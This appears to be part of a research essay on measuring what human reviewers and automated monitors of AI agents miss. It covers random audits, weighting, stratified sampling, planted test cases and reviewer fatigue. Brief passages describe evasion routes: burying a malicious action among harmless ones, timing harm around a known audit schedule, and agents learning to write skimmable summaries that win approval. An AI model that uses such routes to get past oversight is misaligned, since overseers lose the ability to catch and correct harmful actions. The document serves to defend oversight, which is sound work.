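The company first assigns every action a chance of review above zero. This chance can depend on any information available to the software before the draw, such as the monitor's score or the tool involved. Actions that the monitor escalates have a chance of 1. For every other action, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the action if the number is below its chance of review. People shouldn't pick the cases themselves, because nobody could say afterwards what chance the other actions had of being picked.

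At each draw, the software logs the action's chance of being selected for review, whether or not it is selected. Developers may be unable to calculate this chance later, because retuning the monitor changes its scores and thresholds.

Reviewers shouldn't know why a case reached them. A reviewer who knows that a case is a random check will expect it to be harmless, and their verdict won't be comparable with verdicts on escalated actions. Audited actions should therefore appear in the same queue and on the same screen as escalated ones. This is easy if the agent waits for a verdict in both cases, which also lets the reviewer prevent any harm. If the delay would be too long, the company can audit actions after they have run, when the reviewer can see their effects. It can disguise these cases by mixing them with escalated ones that another reviewer has already decided.

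Finally, the developers weight each label by one over the action's chance of review, both when they estimate the monitor's recall and when they train the next monitor.

### Why the weighting works

Let *p* be an action's chance of review, and let *H* be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if not. If someone reviews the action, it adds *H*/*p* to the weighted count of harmful actions. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore *p* × *H*/*p* = *H*, so the weighted count over all actions equals, on average, the true number of harmful ones.

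Because *p* cancels, the estimate is unbiased even if the monitor's scores are useless. It fails if some actions have no chance of review or if the log records the wrong probability of review. It also counts only the harm that reviewers recognise, so any harm they miss lowers the estimate.

Random sampling also doesn't require the assumptions behind the bail and hospital corrections, because no hidden factor can influence which unescalated actions get a label.

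### Stripe's fraud model

Manapat, who was a manager at the payments company Stripe, explains in the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018) how the company applied this method to card fraud. A model scores each payment and, in his example, blocks those that score above 50. Stripe normally learns of fraud when a cardholder disputes a charge. A blocked payment produces no charge, so nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

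In Manapat's account, developers train a replacement a year later with the same process, the same features and the same amount of data, and the new model is much worse. He says that the drop is too large to be explained by fraudsters adapting. The first model had been blocking the fraud it recognised, so few examples of that fraud remained to learn from. In the abstract of a 2015 talk with the same title, Manapat says that the new model will be biased towards the fraud that the old one let through.

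The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. Manapat works through it with invented figures for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | Allowed | Fraud among those allowed | Weight | Estimated fraud |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

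The model has caught an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. The developers weight payments the same way when they train the next model, so each payment they let through represents 20 similar payments.

A flat 5% rate lets through payments that are almost certainly fraudulent as often as doubtful ones. In the later version, the chance of letting a payment through is highest just above the threshold and falls as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. Manapat imagines a risk team with a budget of $10,000 a month for losses from fraud it deliberately lets through. Under the later version, most of that budget goes to payments for which the model's prediction is least certain.

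The drawback is that rare cases get very large weights. A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through, for example, has a weight of 10,000. When Stripe first tracked precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall over a rolling 90-day window, its estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Payments also aren't independent, since a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session. Similarly, when a reviewer denies an agent's action, the agent will usually look for another route. A company that audits actions before they run might therefore sample whole sessions. Auditing afterwards doesn't affect the session, so a company that does this can sample single actions.

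An audit of unescalated actions is in one respect much easier to justify than Stripe's experiment. Stripe had to accept real fraud to get its labels. Unescalated actions run whether or not anyone audits them, so the only added burdens are the reviewers' time and any delay.

### How many reviews an audit needs

Suppose the company in the running example reviews 3,000 of its 98,000 unescalated actions, chosen uniformly at random, and judges every one correctly. The 98,000 include 80 harmful actions, so the audit would find between two and three harmful actions on average. Each harmful action found represents about 33 unescalated actions, so finding two would give an estimate of 65 missed harms, and finding three would give 98.

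About one time in twelve, the audit would find no harmful actions. The monitor could still be missing some. If 0.1% of the unescalated actions were harmful, 3,000 random reviews would find none about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard the company could rule out only rates above 0.1%. In general, this limit is 3 divided by the number of reviews. As many as 98 of the 98,000 unescalated actions could therefore be harmful. With 120 harmful actions among those escalated, recall would be at least 120/218, or 55%. Without the audit, the lower limit would be 0.12%.

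A precise estimate requires reviewing far more actions. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ask how social media platforms could meet a European requirement to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They aim to estimate the rate of missed violations to within 20% of its true value. The company would have to review more than half of its 98,000 unescalated actions to reach that precision.

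Mistaken denials can also spoil an audit. If reviewers deny 1% of harmless actions, as in the running example, 3,000 reviews will produce about 30 mistaken denials and two or three correct ones. After weighting, the estimate would be about 1,000 missed harms instead of 80, so someone has to check every denial before it counts. Meta's *precision metric* page describes a similar check on its samples of moderated posts. Two people may review the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

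### Stratified sampling

In a simple random sample, most of the reviewed actions look entirely safe. Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose 8,000 unescalated actions have medium scores and include 60 of the harms, while the other 90,000 have low scores and include 20. The company reviews 1,600 actions from the first group and 900 from the second.

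| Group | Actions | Harmful | Reviewed | Weight | Expected finds | Weighted finds |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Escalated | 2,000 | 120 | 2,000 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Middling score | 8,000 | 60 | 1,600 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Low score | 90,000 | 20 | 900 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

The weights add up to 100,000, so the reviewed actions represent all the traffic. On average, their weighted harm rate equals the true rate of 0.2%, whereas the rate among escalated actions alone is 6%. The audit finds about 12 harmful actions instead of two or three, with 500 fewer reviews.

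The estimate for low-score actions is still very poor. An audit finds an average of 0.2 harmful actions there, so about 82% of audits find none and most of the rest find one. The estimate is therefore usually 0 and sometimes 100, but never the true figure of 20. The monitor's true recall is 60%, but even if the estimate for the middling group happens to be exactly 60, the company will put recall at 67% when it finds no harmful actions among the low scores and at 43% when it finds one. By the same rule as before, finding none in 900 reviews is consistent with up to 300 harmful actions among the 90,000.

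A single find with a weight of 100 can also distort the next monitor, which may learn an accidental detail of that action. Developers can make better use of the find by investigating it and searching the log for similar actions, but they should exclude any they find this way from the weighted estimate because those actions were not randomly sampled.

The best way to divide the reviews depends on what the company wants from them. The standard error, a measure of the typical chance error, is about 47 harmful actions under the plan in the table and 55 for a simple random sample of 2,500 actions. The textbook rule for minimizing it gives each group a share of the reviews proportional to its size times √(*h*(1 − *h*)), where *h* is the group's harm rate. About 1,650 reviews would then go to low-score actions, and the standard error would fall to 40. But the audit would find only six or seven harmful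 actions, so a company that mainly wants training examples might prefer the plan in the table.

The company doesn't know the harm rates in advance, so Wei and colleagues suggest reviewing a small pilot sample from each group and using the results to decide how many more actions to draw from each. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless case to each pilot, so that a group with no violations in its pilot still gets some further reviews.

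They tested this on 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of which people had labelled toxic. A simple keyword filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate how many it missed, they grouped the remaining comments by a separate model's scores. The best version of this method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people still label a random sample from every group. The monitor's own scores can therefore safely define the groups in the running example.

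### How content platforms measure what they miss

Social media companies have run audits like this for years. Facebook (2019) defined prevalence as the share of content views that go to content breaking its rules. Its staff estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of what people saw. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08%. The running example has similar rates, 0.2% for all actions and 0.08% for unescalated ones, so the platforms' sample sizes roughly indicate how many actions a precise audit would need to review.

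YouTube samples thousands of views a day. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid for, explains that YouTube divides views into four strata by risk score and puts views of videos without a score in a fifth. An audit of agents needs a similar stratum for actions that the monitor failed to score, because otherwise those actions would have no chance of review. YouTube adjusts the number of reviews in each stratum daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests that 30 days might be better when rates are changing fast.

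In Barnett's illustration, with 4,000 reviews a day and a true rate of 0.2%, a single day's estimate has a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, more than a quarter of the rate. YouTube gets a more precise estimate by combining days. For the first quarter of 2021, it used hundreds of thousands of reviews to report a rate of 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. Splitting the four scored strata into eight lowered the daily standard error only to 0.052 percentage points.

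Pinterest bases each item's chance of selection on its number of views and its risk score, rather than using fixed groups (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Across three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. An audit of agents could replace views with the damage an action might do, so that commands affecting a customer database are selected more often than edits to a scratch file.

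Pinterest's dashboards also report an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 2,500 audited actions in the stratified example, it is about 1,060. When it is this far below the number of reviews, a few heavily weighted cases could dominate the result. But it doesn't fully measure precision, because it ignores which strata contain the harmful actions. The stratified plan still has a smaller standard error than a simple random sample of 2,500.

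The measured rate of harm can change when labelling changes, even if the harm itself doesn't. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appears to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes this to better reviewer training and review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. Google's *Transparency Report* says YouTube's rate will rise if its rules expand to cover a new type of content. A company that retrains its auditors should therefore have them relabel some old cases before it compares the new harm rate with the old one.

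### Learning when only one decision gives feedback

An audit takes reviewers' time now and improves the monitor later. Computer scientists study this trade-off as "apple tasting", named after a sorter who must taste an apple to learn whether it is good. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a model in which a program accepts or rejects each case and gets feedback only when it accepts. For a monitor, accepting a case corresponds to escalating an action.

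A program in this position has to accept some cases it expects to be wrong about, because it would otherwise never discover its mistakes. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts learning as successful if the program's mistakes, beyond those of the best available rule, grow more slowly than the number of cases. Suppose some available rule is always right. With full feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of cases. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases bring ten times as many mistakes. This theory counts a needless review and a missed harm as one mistake each, so a company can't use it to decide how many reviews to pay for.

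In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulate a bank that lends without such exploration. The bank expects to profit if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. It sets a minimum credit score, trains a model on the resulting repayments and then lends according to the model. When the initial minimum was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. The researchers also prove that a lender that starts out too strict can stay that way forever if it changes its rule only in response to errors on loans it has made.

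Their solution is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of case some chance of receiving the decision that reveals its label. One version always accepts cases above a threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of acceptance starts at one half and falls towards zero but never reaches it. A monitor could escalate actions in the same way, although the company would probably want to start below one half and set a minimum chance to keep the weights from getting too large.

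Kilbertus and colleagues tested exploring policies in simulated parole decisions, using records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, their cumulative total was also higher, even counting the losses from early exploration. The simulation treated the county's records as ground truth, although the researchers note that these probably had selective labels too.

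Exploration in parole means releasing some people at random, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that this raises ethical questions. Exploration by a monitor only requires extra reviews. The company can also explore less as it learns. For example, it can review half of the actions that use a new tool in the tool's first week, then one in a hundred once several thousand have proved harmless.

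Learning does not strictly require random draws. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a widely applicable method that doesn't use them, and Kilbertus and colleagues note that accepting every *n*th case would also work. Random draws are still safer for an audit, because a fixed interval can coincide with a pattern in the agents' work, such as a nightly job, and someone who discovers the interval can time a harmful action to avoid review.

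### Denied actions

Stripe could let a few suspicious payments through because it knew roughly how much it could lose. But a company can't delete a customer's database to find out whether a reviewer was right to deny the command, so it needs other evidence to judge denied actions.

One source is a second review by someone who doesn't know the first verdict. The example log has only 79 denials, so the company could recheck all of them and find most of the 19 that were mistaken. It would also need to recheck a random sample of the 1,921 approvals, because rechecking just the denials would correct mistakes in only one direction and make the log look more lenient than the reviewers should have been.

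A second review gives representative results only if the cases in it are representative. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases, and it missed 17% of them. That set leaves out harmful actions that nobody denied or flagged, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

A larger analysis from August 2026 has the same weakness. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic would also have to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions to compare the two modes across all sessions.

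The other source is replay, in which the company restores a copy of the system from before the denied action and runs the action there. This works well for a script that might overwrite files, since an auditor can compare the copy before and after. It works less well for actions that affect anything outside the copy. Anthropic notes that sandboxes need configuring for each new capability and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A script that would have uploaded a password may fail in a sandbox without a network, and so look harmless. Replay also can't show what people wanted. Replaying the deletion of shared branches would show which branches disappear, but not whether a colleague still needed them.

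### Privacy, cost and tired auditors

An auditor may have to read a user's messages, code and passwords to judge an action. Users can reasonably refuse, and Anthropic drew its flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. Accounts that don't opt in have no chance of being reviewed, so reweighting the sample can't correct for their absence. If companies with sensitive data opt in less often, the sample will underrepresent the accounts where a leak would do the most damage. Hiding passwords from auditors protects users but can conceal harm, for example when an agent copies a password into a public file.

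If auditors worked as fast as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw the full log of earlier steps, the stratified audit of 2,500 actions would take about 27 hours, or a little over two hours per harmful action found. The simple random sample of 3,000 would take 32 hours, or about 13 hours per harmful action found.

Auditors are also prone to the inattention that made the original verdicts unreliable. Only one in 4,500 of the low-score actions is harmful, so someone who reviews 900 of them will probably see only harmless ones. Hiding the audited actions among the escalated ones helps, but it lowers the harmful share of the queue from 6% to about 3%. Since people are more likely to miss things that are rare, the audit could make reviewers worse at judging the escalated actions.

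Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut the cost per label by about 95%, and that the model performed about as well as human reviewers on cases labelled by experts. People still check a random subsample every day. The company in the running example could likewise have a model label the 2,500 audited actions, with people checking all its denials and a random share of its approvals. If they check one approval in ten, a harmful low-scoring action that they find among the approvals has a weight of 1,000, because it had a one in a hundred chance of being selected for the audit and then a one in ten chance of being checked by a person. Pinterest's labelling model is separate from the models that enforce its rules, and an audit likewise needs a labelling model that developers have not trained on the old verdicts.

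## Measuring and reducing what reviewers miss

Random audits and verdicts on escalated actions count only the harm that auditors or reviewers recognise. The company in the running example can recheck its 79 denials and confirm that 60 of them stopped real harm, but it can't learn from this how many harmful actions its reviewers approved. To find out, it can give reviewers actions that it already knows to be harmful or harmless.

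### Planted test cases

A planted test case is an action known to be harmful or harmless that a company puts in the review queue to test its reviewers. The simplest way to make a harmful one is to take a real escalated action and change a detail, such as the recipient of a file or the folder that a command deletes. Harmful cases can also come from past incidents or from attacks written by security testers. The software shows the request on the usual screen with a believable history, but never runs the action, even if the reviewer approves it. Some planted cases should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who denied everything would get a perfect score.

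The share of planted harmful cases that reviewers approve is an estimate of their miss rate. If they approve 50 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the true miss rate extends about two standard errors either way, from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many cases.

Dividing the confirmed catches by the catch rate gives the number of harmful actions in the queue. Here that is 60 / 0.5 = 120, the correct number, so reviewers must have approved 60. With a catch rate of 40% the result would be 150, and with 60% it would be 100. Audits need the same correction. If auditors catch only half of the harmful actions they review, the company has to double its estimate of how many the monitor let pass.

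This only works if the planted cases resemble the real harm. The reviewers catch 60% of familiar harm but 20% of unfamiliar harm. If all the planted cases are familiar, the estimate is 60 / 0.6 = 100 harmful actions, which is 20 too low. An even mix of the two kinds gives a catch rate of 40% and an estimate of 150, which is too high because three quarters of the real harm in the queue is familiar. It is safer to estimate each kind separately, which gives 54 / 0.6 = 90 familiar and 6 / 0.2 = 30 unfamiliar harmful actions, or 120 in total. But nobody can plant a kind of harm they haven't thought of, and reviewers probably miss more of those kinds, so the estimate will usually still be too low.

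Planted cases must stay out of the training labels. If reviewers approved 50 of them and the log kept these as ordinary approvals, the number of harmful actions labelled safe would rise from 60 to 110. If developers corrected the labels and trained on the cases, the monitor would learn the habits of whoever wrote them, and developers could no longer use similar cases to test it. The software should mark planted cases in a field that reviewers can't see and leave them out of every training set. An agent like Hedwig, which updates its weights after each verdict, must skip the update after a planted case. If a user clicks "don't ask again" on a planted request, the software must not create a rule.

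### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Many airports routinely plant test cases. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. European rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

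Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. To find out how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projections per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, because by then most screeners scored near the top and their scores differed less. A company with a handful of reviewers can therefore estimate the team's miss rate long before it can fairly rank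 the people in it.

The researchers also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who did better on projections were more likely to find the real items, but they found only 79% of them, a lower rate than for the projections. One reason may be that some projections are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated about a third of such images as unrealistic. A planted command could also be easy to recognise, for instance if it deleted a folder that wasn't mentioned in the agent's task, and reviewers' scores would then be too high.

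Planting threats can also improve detection. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulated video surveillance task in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats appeared more often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter among similar ones. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials containing the letter among 250 ordinary trials, the students found more of the rare letters in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

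The benefit did not carry over to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted trials contained the same letter, students got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain this result. Letters are much simpler than shell commands, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of a category might help people find the rest of it. But if a company plants only familiar harm, its reviewers may get better at catching only that kind. This would widen the gap between the miss rates for familiar and unfamiliar harm, and uneven miss rates make a monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts rank actions in the wrong order.

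Planting harmful actions changes how reviewers behave, so a measured miss rate describes reviewers who are getting planted cases. Adding 100 harmful actions to the queue of 2,000 raises its harmful share from 6% to 10.5%. A company that ran this test for a week and then stopped would probably overestimate how well its reviewers did for the rest of the year. It could instead add 20 to every queue of 2,000, which raises the harmful share only to 6.9%, and reach 100 planted cases after five queues.

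### A field experiment on labelling rare events

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted cases should be as rare as real harm or common enough to keep reviewers alert. They used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. Two thirds of the pictures needed labels, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after judging each picture. Their results on this third determined the prizes.

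The researchers varied the share of known-answer pictures that showed blasts and the way people gave their answers. For half of the groups, 20% of the known-answer pictures showed blasts, the same share as in the pictures to be labelled. For the other half, 50% did. Within each half, one group answered yes or no and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

When 20% of the pictures with known answers showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the pictures they had to label and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the harmless cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the same pictures, because the known answers had led them to expect more blasts.

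Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm false alarms do. In the running example, reviewers wrongly deny 1% of the 1,880 harmless actions in the queue, or about 19. If practice on balanced cases raised that rate to 5%, they would wrongly deny 94, and many users would notice.

Asking for probabilities made little difference to individuals' miss rates, but it reduced misses once the researchers combined nine people's answers for each picture. In the groups where blasts made up 20% of the known answers, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, and averaged probabilities missed considerably fewer. Averaging can preserve the information that several people were unsure, which is lost in a yes-or-no vote.

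The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the pictures with known answers. Their method, called recalibration, turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *f*(*p*), by the formula

ln(*f*(*p*) / (1 − *f*(*p*))) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

They chose the α and β that made the corrected probabilities best fit the known answers. Raising β raises every probability, and α controls how far the probabilities spread out. In the 20% groups, correcting each person separately raised individuals' misses to about 58%, and averaging nine of these corrected answers barely helped. The averages were much too low. In one set, about three quarters of the pictures rated between 29% and 43% likely to show a blast actually did. Applying a second correction to the averages cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

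These effects persisted in the image classifiers that Epping and colleagues trained on each set of labels and tested against the true answers. Classifiers trained on the combined yes-or-no labels from the 20% group missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Among the 20% groups, the classifiers trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. However, all the classifiers gave less accurate probabilities than the labels they had learned from, so developers still have to check a model's probabilities after training it on good labels.

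The largest gains came after averaging nine verdicts, but an oversight log usually has only one per action. A company can still use the slider for cases it sends to several people. It would also need plenty of planted cases to fit the correction, and those cases would have to resemble the real ones.

The advice that transfers most easily is to use separate cases for measuring reviewers and for training them. For measurement, Epping and colleagues recommend a set in which the rare event is as rare as in real work. For training, the company can choose the mix that best counteracts people's biases, such as half harmful and half harmless, and tell reviewers the answer after each verdict. Reviewers shouldn't get answers to the measurement cases, or they may start to recognise them. Threat image projection uses the same images for both purposes, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether detection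 rates at the airport they studied rose because screeners had become more skilled or because they had come to recognise the images.

### Second reviews and the Dawid–Skene model

Known answers take work to produce, so a company may also want to learn from disagreements between people who review the same action independently. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search helped with rare targets in one study but not in another.

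A majority vote can catch less harm than a single reviewer. If each of three reviewers independently catches a harmful action with probability *p*, at least two of them catch it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is higher than *p* only if *p* is above one half. A vote of three would raise the catch rate for familiar harm from 60% to 65%, but lower the rate for unfamiliar harm from 20% to 10%. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in earlier data from students who judged blood cells when only 10% were blasts. Individuals missed 51% of the blasts, and majorities of seven missed more. If a single denial is enough to stop an action, three independent reviewers would catch 49% of unfamiliar harm, but they would also wrongly deny about 3% of harmless actions instead of 1%.

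A better way to combine verdicts accounts for each reviewer's reliability. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with a guess about which actions are harmful, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates each reviewer's miss rate and rate of wrong denials, and uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each action is harmful. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

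Suppose that 6% of the actions in the queue are harmful, and that each of three reviewers misses half of the harmful actions and wrongly denies 1% of the harmless ones. One reviewer denies an action and the other two approve it. The odds of harm start at 6 to 94. The denial multiplies them by 0.5/0.01, or 50, and each approval multiplies them by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51. The action therefore has a 45% chance of being harmful, although a majority vote would label it safe.

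Two reviewers are too few for this method. Their verdicts supply three independent proportions (both deny, only the first denies, only the second denies), but there are five unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers supply seven proportions for seven unknowns. The method also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. If none of them knows that a command is dangerous, they all approve it, and the method rates the command as safe and the reviewers as highly accurate. Planted cases partly fix this because they reveal error rates that agreement between reviewers would hide.

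Some disagreements between reviewers aren't mistakes. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judged 125 deliberately difficult actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. People may differ less than these personas, but a model that treats every disagreement as a reviewer's error will count a difference in risk tolerance as a miss.

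### Capture-recapture

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking one batch, releasing it, and later catching a second. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The estimate is the size of the first batch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish caught both times.

A company can do the same with two ways of detecting harm, provided someone confirms every catch. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is a good check on the method because each tester saw one dangerous command, so the true total is 1,053. People caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137. The estimated total is 143 × 937 / 137, or 978, which is 75 too low.

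The estimated total is 7% too low, but the error is much larger for the commands that both people and the classifier missed. The estimate implies 35 such commands, when there were actually 110. People, the classifier or both caught the other 943, so that part of the total was never in doubt. The method assumes that a command caught by one is no more likely to be caught by the other, but people mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught. The overlap was therefore larger than the method assumes, which made the estimate too low.

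The same thing happens in the running example even if two reviewers never influence each other. Suppose a second reviewer with the same abilities judges the whole queue and also catches 60 of the 120 harmful actions. On average, the two reviewers' catches would overlap on 33.6 actions, mostly familiar ones, so the estimate would be 60 × 60 / 33.6, or about 107 instead of 120. Separate estimates for familiar and unfamiliar harm would fix this in principle, but the reviewers would both catch only about one unfamiliar action, too few for a stable estimate. Capture-recapture is most useful as a rough minimum, and it works better with two detectors that fail for different reasons, such as a person reading the request and a program checking which files changed.

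### Changing how people review

Once a company can measure its miss rate, it can try to lower it, for example by sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than it does with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The best evidence for cutting requests this way is still a simulation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. Escalating every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions, the best rate, let 42% through. An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, this attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions against a monitor that escalated most routine actions. Against a more selective monitor,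 it always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Fewer escalations also mean fewer verdicts, so a company that makes this change needs random audits more.

Session limits have been tested on airport security screeners at work. European airports may have a screener inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, a limit that probably came from laboratory research on simpler tasks, according to Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023). In a laboratory experiment described in the thesis, screeners kept up their performance for a full hour, with or without breaks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then let 22 airport screeners work for up to an hour at a time over four months (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). Their detection rate fell during a session only when bags were coming through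 quickly, because they sped up to cope. They could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show that anyone can safely work for an hour. An earlier study cited in that paper found that detection fell from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes among screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute. For reviewers of agents, a cap on requests per minute may therefore matter more than a cap on session length.

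A third option is to hide the monitor's recommendation until the reviewer has decided. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared two kinds of decision aid with 290 participants. One recommended an answer, and the other helped people weigh the possible answers themselves. Accuracy was the same, but people who got recommendations settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors, and experts were as susceptible as novices. A company that looked only at its reviewers' accuracy would miss this change, which could greatly affect a monitor trained on their verdicts.

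Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which, for one-off decisions, this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, where three measures of this type failed. Someone reviewing an agent's action also knows that the monitor escalated it, which hints that the action is suspicious. Mixing in randomly audited actions weakens that hint.

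Asking reviewers for a reason might slow them down enough to think, but they can easily write something empty. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who missed defects had often run generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some misread evidence of it. They could honestly have given "the tests pass" as the reason for many of their wrong approvals. It is more useful to ask reviewers what they checked that could have led to a denial.

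Reasons for denials also help developers separate actions that reviewers considered dangerous from those they just didn't want, which they can't do from the verdict alone. Collecting these reasons takes little time. If each takes 15 seconds to give, reviewers would spend 20 minutes on the 79 denials in the example, compared with eight hours on the 1,921 approvals.

Reviewers can also judge an agent's plan before it starts, instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the alternatives to approving single actions, a practice it says is already under strain. Users seem to want something in between. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) asked for checkpoints during a task, not just at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step needed checking. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often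 than permission prompts, which at least suggests that they read the plans.

Plan review is weak because an agent may not do what its plan says, or may do it in a harmful way. A plan to "send the auditor a summary" doesn't reveal that the file will contain raw invoices. Approving a plan is therefore different from approving each action that follows, and the oversight log should record plan approvals separately from verdicts on actions. If developers copied the plan's approval onto every later step, they would fill the training data with approvals of actions that nobody had seen.

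### When friction backfires

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that such measures should work together, because supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. They also warn that if developers train an agent to win approval, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. A better monitor wouldn't correct this, because the agent would be getting better at passing human review.

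They propose adding deliberate friction, such as having reviewers record their own view first or asking them at risky moments, "what evidence would change your mind?" They also suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and present all its changes together. Companies would plant known errors and respond to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. They would also watch for reviews that get shorter as the work gets more complex, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The reviewer should not benefit from approval, which rules out the usual arrangement in which a developer approves their own coding agent's actions.

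Mitchell and colleagues assembled this list from research in other fields and did not test it on agents. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to score well on whatever is measured. A reviewer who knows that the company tracks review times can leave each request open for a minute while doing something else. Planted cases are harder to game, and like breaks and changes of task, they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

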